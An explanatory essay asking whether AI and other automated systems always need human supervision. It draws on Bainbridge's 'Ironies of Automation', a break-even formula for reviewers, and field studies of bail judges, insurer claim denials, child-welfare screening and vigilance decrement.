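# Does AI always need human supervision? The evidence from everyday automated systems

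## What the claim that AI always needs supervision can mean

Human supervision of an automated system, also called human oversight, is the work people do when they monitor a machine, check and correct its results, or stop it. The machine may be a lift, a train, a program that assesses benefit claims or an AI model that reads X-rays. Engineers were already arguing in the 1970s about how much of this work could ever be eliminated. The argument has since widened because AI systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, now make or influence decisions that officials, doctors and drivers used to make. One common view is that AI will always need a human supervisor.

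Much of the evidence on that answer comes from ordinary automation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions), covers AI and rule-based programs together. That makes sense, since a benefits office has the same worry about its reviewers whichever kind of program it runs. But the comparison has limits, because modern AI systems are harder to understand than older machines and can get worse over time as the world changes and their training data goes out of date, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

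### An early version of the claim

K. S. Bibby and three colleagues made the claim in a 1975 conference paper on the human role in control systems. They wrote that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, "need human beings for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement". Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, quoted this statement in the opening paragraph of *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms that researchers still cite.

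Supervision is only one of the five jobs on Bibby's list, and the only one that would justify keeping a person at the control desk. If a power network ran for years with nobody watching the controls, people would still have to string new lines and replace old transformers, and most of Bibby's sentence would still be true.

### Five claims in one sentence

"AI always needs human supervision" can stand for at least five different claims:

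1. The performance claim: a system with a human supervisor always does better than the same system without one.
2. The life-cycle claim: every system needs people somewhere between its design and its scrapping.
3. The for-now claim: today's AI needs supervision, though later systems may not.
4. The moral claim: people ought to supervise machines however few errors the machines make.
5. The legal claim: the law requires supervision.

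The performance claim is usually made without attribution. The idea that putting a human in the process automatically brings both oversight and better performance is so common online that it dominates AI-generated search summaries of the subject, according to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). The EDPS lists as a flawed assumption the similar claim that systems combining human and machine work better. Because the performance claim contains an "always", a single well-measured task in which the machine does better alone would refute it. Testing it requires comparing the human-AI team with the machine alone, but much of the enthusiasm for such teams rests on comparisons with the human alone.

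*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of the scores, so that experiments with different scales can be compared. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger update from the same group, found a gain of 0.53 over people alone across 1,955 comparisons, and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two across the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself.

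These averages don't quite settle the matter, because sometimes the person was better than the AI, and in those cases the shortfall is not evidence about removing the supervisor. Results also differed enormously from study to study, and the experiments covered every sort of collaboration, including writing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but that adding a person made things worse where the AI outperformed people. They also found losses in tasks that involved making decisions, which is most of what supervisors do. A supervisor lowers accuracy whenever they change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, and a stronger AI leaves fewer wrong answers to correct. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the human contribution has repeatedly been negative where the AI is stronger,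 unless the collaboration was carefully designed. So the performance claim is false as a universal rule, though supervision can still help in any particular task.

Bibby and colleagues are most naturally read as making the life-cycle claim. Refuting it would take a system that other machines designed, repaired and retired, with no person involved at any stage, and nothing in everyday use comes near that. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue for a stronger version, that systems work only because the people in them keep adapting, since no designer foresees the conditions of real use. In one of their examples, operating theatre staff had to go through an elaborate set-up of a new patient monitor before each procedure, because the display as delivered did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The stronger version is easier to test, because a machine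 that worked through its daily routine for long stretches with nobody adapting anything would count against it.

Forkast, a trade-news site, gives the clearest statement of the for-now claim. It explains in a glossary entry that companies keep a human in the loop because current AI models "lack reliable judgment about when they are wrong". A current system that does a task as well without supervision refutes that reason for that task. The for-now claim also includes a forecast that later systems may not need supervision. Only evidence that people keep adding something however good the machine becomes would count against that forecast, and the split in the experiments points the other way. Forkast also gives a second reason for supervision, that decisions with legal, ethical or financial consequences call for accountable human sign-off. A better model would remove the first reason but not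 the second.

That second reason belongs to the moral claim, which is hard to find anyone making in its pure form. The EDPS comes close in a briefing that calls it essential that systems do not make "autonomous, uncontrolled decisions that affect individuals' fundamental rights". But the same briefing counts oversight as effective only when it improves outcomes, whereas someone who held the pure claim would want a human supervisor even for a system that never erred. No error rate can refute the pure claim, so evidence matters only where the argument relies on a fact, such as that the supervisor really considers the case and can change the result.

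The legal claim is the easiest to check, because one can look up the law. Gaube and colleagues cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. One AI system that may lawfully run unsupervised is enough to refute the claim that the law always requires supervision, and Article 14 leaves room for many because it covers only high-risk systems. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, explains that the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, also permits some decisions based solely on automated processing, with human intervention as a safeguard for the person affected.

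### Where the person stands

People who agree that a system needs supervision may mean different arrangements. A human in the loop must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can step in. A human in command sets the goals and limits, reviews overall results and can withdraw the system, but does not follow individual cases.

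The phrase "human in the loop" is often used for all three. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper that helped popularise the three terms, distinguishes between them and adds that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It may not be possible when a weapon has to react within seconds. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, a blog post by a practitioner with years in defence technology, gives the example of the Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since 1980. People decide when to switch it on and off, but in automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without anyone's approval, because the crew would have only two or three seconds to react.

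A job title also reveals little about how much the person can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car's route planner. The planner might propose one route, which the driver can only accept or reject. It might offer several for the driver to choose from. Or the driver and planner might arrive at a route by going back and forth over departure time, stops and type of road. All three versions involve a human, but in the first the driver can block a route without being able to improve it.

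### Noticing, deciding, intervening

Whatever the position, a supervisor has to notice that something may be wrong, decide whether it calls for action, and intervene if it does. The EDPS defines oversight similarly, as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to step in. Gaube and colleagues split the decision into assessing the risk and choosing a response. In their example, an AI tool reads head scans for bleeding. The radiologist has to see that the tool has made a mistake, judge that it endangers the patient, choose to overrule the tool and change the report.

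A supervisor needs information to notice a problem, competence to decide what to do, and authority and time to intervene. If a supervisor can't do one of these jobs, the other two achieve little. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its members could not intervene, whatever they noticed or decided.

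The three jobs don't have to be done by one person or on the spot. Gaube and colleagues describe a slower kind of oversight, in which a developer monitors results over days or weeks and retrains the model if its accuracy slips. This keeps a human in command, but it comes too late for patients whose scans the tool has already misread. Machines can also do some of the work, such as when an alarm detects a problem or an automatic brake intervenes.

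### A home thermostat

All five claims apply to the thermostat, a device most readers own. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature somebody has chosen, and turns the heating on or off.

Suppose a person had to approve every switch a thermostat makes. If the thermostat compares the temperature with its setting once a minute, it makes 1,440 comparisons a day, many of them while the person is asleep. The person has no better thermometer, so disagreeing with the thermostat would be a mistake. Supervision would add only delay and occasional errors, so the performance claim fails in this case.

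Thermostats do go wrong and need a person to correct them. For example, a sensor on a sunny wall will leave the rest of the house cold. The residents notice the cold and move the sensor, and nobody has to watch the thermostat switch the heating on and off. Moving the sensor is adjustment on Bibby's list.

The life-cycle claim is trivially true. People design a thermostat, wire it in, set it to 19 degrees and change its battery. But people also design and maintain bicycles and bridges, so the claim doesn't help us identify which artefacts need watching. People arguing about AI often observe, correctly, that even a thermostat needs people, and then conclude that a person should check the machine's decisions. That conclusion requires the performance claim or the moral one.

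If the claim means that supervision is needed for now, it is no longer true of room heating. Someone once had to tend the fire, but later devices could heat a room without anyone tending them.

The moral claim has little force when people heat their own homes. It has more if a landlord locks the tenants' thermostat at 16 degrees. The device is exactly as accurate as before, but the landlord now has power over the tenants, so they might fairly ask for a person who will listen to them.

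The European Commission wanted legal supervision requirements to depend on how much harm an AI application could do. An application that suggests an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses a cancer, so it could face less stringent supervision. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) also accepts that lower-risk uses may justify lighter approaches. A thermostat is closer in risk to the book application than to the cancer one.

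### Bainbridge on both sides

Bainbridge wrote that there will always be "a substantial human involvement with automated systems", and she gave two reasons. Automating some modes of operation may cost more than the product is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Neither reason is that people supervise well. She thought the monitor of a fully specified computer decision had "an impossible task", because the designers brought in the computer when human judgement was not good enough, and then asked a human to judge whether its decisions were acceptable. Both of her reasons can also weaken, since automation gets cheaper and the public can get used to it. Her "always" is a forecast about costs and attitudes, and it may be right for a chemical plant and wrong for a lift.

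Bainbridge recommended that a system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where stopping is dangerous or expensive, as with an aircraft in the air, which a person or an automatic system has to stabilise first, her recommendation depended on how quickly the failure unfolds. If the process can safely run on for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down. If there is less time, heavily practised responses may still give the operator some more. If the failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost to build. She advised against building the plant if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

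## Reviewing a machine's recommendation before it takes effect

People usually picture human supervision of an AI system as a human in the loop, who accepts or changes each recommendation. A bail judge who is given a computed risk score works this way, and so does a programmer who approves each command a coding tool proposes. Whether the person makes the results more accurate depends on three rates.

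### The break-even point

Let p be the system's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer notices and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. After the review, some of the system's errors remain because the reviewer missed them, and they make up p(1 − c) of all cases. The reviewer has also spoiled some cases that were right, which make up (1 − p)f. So the error rate after review is

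p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Review helps only if this is lower than p, which happens when the reviewer corrects more cases than they spoil. In symbols, pc has to be greater than (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives

p > f / (c + f)

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers. If the system gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer fixes 50 of them and spoils 18 of the other 900, which reduces the total errors from 100 to 68. But if the system gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils about 20, which raises the total from 10 to about 25. This reviewer reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 3.8% (0.02/0.52).

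| System's error rate | Error rate after this reviewer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% |

However good the machine becomes, the right-hand column never drops below about 2%, because the reviewer still overrides 2% of the correct answers. A reviewer who never overrides a correct answer can't do any harm, even with an excellent machine. One who overrides at random changes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so c equals f, and helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. One who approves everything has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero, so the error rate doesn't change.

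A reviewer might also ignore the machine and always give their own answer. On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time would then have a catch rate of 80%, a false override rate of 20% and a break-even point of 20%, so they would help only if the machine is wrong more often than they are. To improve on a machine that is more accurate than they are, reviewers need to know when to defer to it.

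### When some errors cost more

The formula gives every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally harmful. Let A be the harm from leaving one of the system's errors in place and B the harm from an error that the reviewer introduces. Review reduces the total harm if p is above fB/(cA + fB). With the same reviewer, if A is ten times B, the break-even point falls from 3.8% to 0.4%. Reviewing the system with a 1% error rate then reduces the total harm, even though it more than doubles the number of errors. If B is ten times A, the break-even point rises to about 29%. Review also takes the reviewer's time, which can outweigh a small gain in accuracy.

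When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, there is good reason to review only the decisions where it can occur. A doctor who checks an insurer's automated refusals can save a patient thousands of dollars, and at worst makes the insurer pay for something it didn't owe. Checking approvals as well would mostly risk taking away money that the system had correctly awarded to patients.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

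A catch rate measured on one machine may not carry over to another, because it depends on which errors the machine makes. For example, a system might have a 10% error rate, with half of its errors being obvious blunders and the other half coming from misleading records that would fool anybody. A reviewer who catches 80% of the blunders and none of the other errors has a catch rate of 40%. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 2% of correct recommendations, review cuts the error rate to 7.8%. If engineers then fix all the blunders, the machine's error rate falls to 5%, but the same reviewer now catches nothing and still makes wrong overrides, so review raises the error rate to 6.9%.

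A manager who has watched reviewers do well with an early version of a system can't assume they will do well with the next one, because the errors that are easy for people to see may also be the first that developers notice and fix.

Reviewers can also share the machine's mistakes because they saw its answer first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two forms. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, like a pilot who trusts the cockpit warnings and stops checking the instruments. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, like a doctor who orders an invasive test despite reasons against it in the patient's history. According to the earlier research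 they review, time pressure and complicated tasks make automation bias worse, and having to answer to other people reduces it.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, and algorithm aversion raises the false override rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where somebody could in principle know the answer, such as diagnosis, and algorithm aversion in tasks where people predict what someone will do.

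This division is far from strict. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. Staff agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, although only 18% of the inmates it flags as likely to reoffend do so. Such a low rate can be acceptable if missing a violent offender would do great harm. Still, it is hard to believe that staff who know the inmates would disagree with the system so rarely.

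People may also follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She interprets this as evidence that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases somebody against advice might expect more blame if the release goes badly than one who followed advice to release.

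### What experiments have found

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues fits the break-even formula well. Combining people and AI improved performance by 0.46 on the Hedges' g scale (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.66) where people were better than the AI, and reduced it by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) where the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are directly relevant to review.

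One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows how much depends on the reviewer. Participants looked at an item, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than if they had accepted every answer it gave. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To cut the errors from 27% to 10%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. This hypothesis is plausible, and it would explain why reviewers tend to be least useful where the machine is strongest.

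Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested the effect of review more directly by comparing people who could adjust a recommendation with people who had to submit it unchanged. Their 292 participants, many of them students at a Swiss technical university, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. For each student, they saw nine facts, such as family income group and favourite subject, and chose whether to receive an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected the estimates so that the two sources nearly always agreed.

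When participants had to accept the model's estimate as it was, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust the estimate, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in what they submitted. Their predictions were slightly worse, though, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4. This difference is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, a measure of how easily chance could produce such a gap). The pattern of adjustments is more worrying. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply accepting them, but they adjusted 64% of the better estimates and only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. They also made smaller adjustments to the worst estimates.

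Participants had the same nine facts about each student as the model, so they were no better able to spot a student who did far better than those facts suggested. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might do better, but also that real systems may use more information than a person can take in, which would make the reviewer's task harder. Most participants nevertheless thought that a human should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions.

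More recent evidence mostly confirms this. *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 update with a similar overall result, covers generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, and shares almost no studies with the 2024 analysis. It found that the AI's lead over people was concentrated in tasks that involve choosing between options, which is what reviewers usually do. It also found, more encouragingly, that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). The team warns that such comparisons can't establish causes, since the experiments also differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The update is therefore useful support but hardly an independent replication.

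### Judges who override risk scores

Bail judges, unlike laboratory participants, have professional training and a lot at stake. In many American courts, they see a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court and of getting arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

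Measuring whether these overrides helped is difficult for two reasons. First, a lenient judge sees more misconduct simply by releasing more people, so the researchers compared each judge's results with the misconduct expected if the judge had released the same share of defendants, starting with those the algorithm rated safest. Second, nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the rotation of judges through shifts, which makes the judge a defendant gets close to random. They plotted the misconduct rate against the release rate across judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody.

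On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by flipping a coin.

The two groups of judges were similar in age, politics and experience, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that after weaker judges heard about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while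 on release, their release rates for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. The better judges' rates hardly moved.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release a person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a recommendation from a widely used risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the judge's error rate didn't change. The tool by itself did worse than the judge because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though language models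 have improved a great deal since 2024.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and an algorithm ranked defendants by risk, holding the share released constant. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared actual decisions, which also depend on how much risk the tool's designers were willing to accept. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still recommend worse decisions because its cut-off is too strict. In that case a court might change the cut-off and keep the tool, or keep the judge because nobody can agree on a cut-off.

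In a review of the research in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides improve decisions. Researchers score such tools by how often they rate a person who went on to offend as riskier than one who didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The review reports scores from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. The tools make plenty of errors for judges to catch, so a lack of errors can't explain why overrides fail. More likely, most judges can't tell the tools' wrong answers from their right ones.

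People also override recommendations for reasons other than correcting a prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges who received risk scores at sentencing departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they were pursuing other aims. The study found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. At sentencing, a judge may legitimately consider more than the risk of another crime, so it would be unfair to count every departure as an error. The bail study avoids most of this problem because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

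### Signing off denials in seconds

Human review can catch a machine's errors only if the reviewer looks at the case. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, on how the health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. A program checked whether Cigna covered the test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis, and if not, sent the claim to a company doctor to refuse. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine tests.

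No one can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can hardly have caught any errors. They probably never overrode any correct recommendations either. By the formula, the error rate after review was therefore the same as the program's, whatever that was. The doctors added only a signature, which made the refusal look like a medical judgement.

Wilson and colleagues propose asking, whenever someone mentions a human in the loop, what effect the human has on the decision and whether there is any evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, they call the claim humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. This is a good test, but an organisation can fail it without meaning to deceive. A benefits office that gives each official too many cases may end up with reviews as ineffective as those of an insurer that wants the machine's refusals to go through.

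### The child-welfare screeners who caught the errors

The strongest field evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a telephone line for reports of child abuse and neglect decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from government records about the family. If the score for the risk that the child would end up in care was 18 or above, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated.

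The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some database queries return zeros instead of data, so some workers had seen the wrong score. Most of the discrepancies were small, but some were large. No ethics board would let researchers show false scores to child-protection workers, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to see how real reviewers respond to a faulty machine. They recalculated the scores that workers should have seen, in a data set of 11,802 referrals, and compared them with what the workers had done.

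Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that the fault had scored too low and about 30% of the others. Even when the score shown for the risk of going into care was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate a truly high-risk case as if the warning had appeared. Among the families investigated after a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the rest. The workers were therefore finding families who needed help, not just guessing what the repaired model would have displayed.

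Workers did less well with false alarms. They investigated 66% of the calls that the system marked as high-risk, and still investigated 57% of those it had marked by mistake. An unnecessary visit is much less serious than a missed case of abuse, so perhaps they had good reason to lean towards investigating. Reviewers elsewhere can lean towards leniency. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of clerical errors in sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. A single figure for how often reviewers catch errors would hide both patterns.

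The Allegheny study is better evidence about workers catching the tool's errors than about workers overriding it when it was right. A worker who leaves a call uninvestigated never finds out what an investigator would have found, so no one can say how often workers dismissed a correct high score. After the county introduced the tool, the share of investigations that led to no further action fell from 63% to 56%. This suggests that workers did better with the tool than without it, but it is still unknown whether they did better than the tool would have done alone.

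### What the screeners had

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call itself, which was not an input to the model. They could also open the original records and had time to do so, which let them read a family's history even when the fault had turned it into zeros. They had done the job for years without a score and knew how to interpret the records themselves. Finally, they could reject the machine's recommendation, though for the highest scores they had to persuade a supervisor.

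The other reviewers all had the authority to change the recommendation, but authority is easier to grant than information, training or time. Sele and Chugunova's participants could change anything, but had no information that the model lacked. The bail judges had some extra information, but they generally made up their minds from a written report, without having spoken to the defendant, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Cigna's doctors had medical training, but spent almost no time on each claim.

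A county may gradually lose the experience its reviewers gained before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who join later will be able to review its recommendations as well, since they may never learn to read the records without a score beside them. If they can't, a county's reviewers could do well for a few years and then get steadily worse as experienced staff leave, even if the rules and software stay the same.

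Reviewers also need to be motivated to do the job properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that counts this motivation among the conditions for effective oversight, along with control over one's own state, which an exhausted reviewer lacks. The researchers asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were small and didn't measure accuracy.

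### Remedies

One proposal is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer, as two radiologists do in some screening programmes when each reads a scan without knowing the other's verdict. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments that simulated a system like RisCanvi and varied when participants saw the system's assessment. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy, and lowered it more when they saw it before forming their own view. With RisCanvi itself, staff see the assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never have to state their own judgement.

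Deciding first helps reviewers notice errors, but they still need a way to settle disagreements with the machine. Suppose a reviewer is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and the machine on 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of cases, and the machine will be right in more than four out of five of those. A reviewer who always sticks to their first answer will introduce far more errors than they correct. They should override the machine only when they can point to information it didn't have, such as a document missing from its records. If the reviewer has to do the whole task each time, the machine saves no labour.

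Reviewing only the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong takes less work. Suppose the 1% system from the first example can flag the 100 most doubtful cases in every 1,000, and these contain 8 of its 10 errors. The error rate among the flagged cases is 8%, well above the break-even point for the reviewer in that example. The reviewer fixes 4 errors and spoils about 2 correct answers. With the 4 errors the reviewer misses and the 2 in unchecked cases, about 8 people get a wrong answer, compared with 10 without any review and 25 if the reviewer checks everything. This works only if the cases the system flags are the ones where it is likely to be wrong. If it assigns high confidence to its worst mistakes, they take effect without review.

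The evidence for dividing work in this way is promising but limited. Only 3 of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of people or AI alone, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The association in the 2026 update is the best support so far.

Explaining the machine's reasoning is a more popular remedy, but the results are mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but it measured the gain against people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations helped them catch the AI's errors. The Allegheny tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers the model's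 inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have reassured them enough that they stopped opening the records.

Public pressure doesn't seem to make reviewers much better at spotting a machine's errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) looked at bail judges facing re-election. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

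Employers could also choose better reviewers, since a tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm, but good reviewers are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges, but even with tens of thousands of cases, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which ones were good. The number of overrides doesn't help, because good and bad judges overrode at similar rates. To measure a reviewer's catch rate and false override rate, an employer needs cases with known answers, including some the machine got wrong. The obvious method is to mix such cases into the ordinary workload, though measuring how well a reviewer catches rare errors would take a lot of them.

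## Watching a machine that seldom fails

A person who monitors an automated system, known as the human on the loop, usually has nothing to do, unlike a reviewer who approves recommendations and always has a case to consider. The machine flies the aircraft or steers the car, and the person has to take over if it fails. To do that, they must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, and regain control, all of which tend to get harder as failures become rarer.

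### Noticing

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a blank clock face on which a pointer moved one step every second. Now and then it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key when they noticed. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour, and more than a quarter in each of the three half hours that followed. Psychologists call this decline in the ability to notice rare events the vigilance decrement.

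Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't watch something effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She thought it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm had to do it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

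Her conclusion goes further than Mackworth's results, since his observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals in their second hour. But they knew another signal would come within minutes, while a pilot or driver may go years without one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed later research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and found that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when the system rarely fails.

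A more reliable machine leaves fewer errors to catch, and its supervisor also catches a smaller share of them. The break-even formula for reviewers treats the catch rate as fixed, so the case for supervision is weaker than the formula suggests. For example, a supervisor who catches half of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct actions reduces errors overall if the system is wrong more than 3.8% of the time. If errors become rare and the supervisor then catches only 20% of them, the break-even point rises to about 9%.

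People seem to notice more when they do the work themselves. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017), a reassessment of Bainbridge's paper, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than operators who monitored an automatic one.

### Alarms that are usually wrong

Boredom doesn't affect an alarm, but most of its alerts can still be false if faults are rare. Suppose 1 check in 1,000 involves a fault, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal checks. In 100,000 checks, it will sound for 99 of the 100 faults and 999 of the 99,900 normal checks, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alerts will be real. At one check a minute, an operator working eight-hour shifts will hear about five false alarms per shift and a real one roughly every other shift.

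If a machine has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks and its alarm has a 1% false-alarm rate, the person watching it hears about ten false alarms for every real one. That person will soon respond more slowly, or stop responding. Making the machine more reliable makes this worse. If engineers reduce faults to 1 in 10,000 checks, only about 1% of the alarms are real. Even at the original fault rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive, but then it misses more faults.

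Alarms also break, and Bainbridge pointed out that operators are unlikely to notice a broken one if everything has worked well for a long time. She suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary, but warned that a control room full of flashing red lights would confuse people.

### Understanding

Bainbridge wrote that operators who ran plants by hand used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has had no such preparation and must act on very little information.

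Monitoring would be easier if a person could follow the computer's decisions as it made them. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible partly because a computer applies fully specified rules faster than a person can and takes more factors into account. She considered making the computer work at a pace and by methods that a person can follow, but this may make it less efficient.

Her argument applies to checking the computer's reasoning, but a monitor can still notice something the computer has missed. A driver who sees a person in the road can tell that the car should be braking without knowing how its software works. Monitors, like the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, are most useful when they have information of their own.

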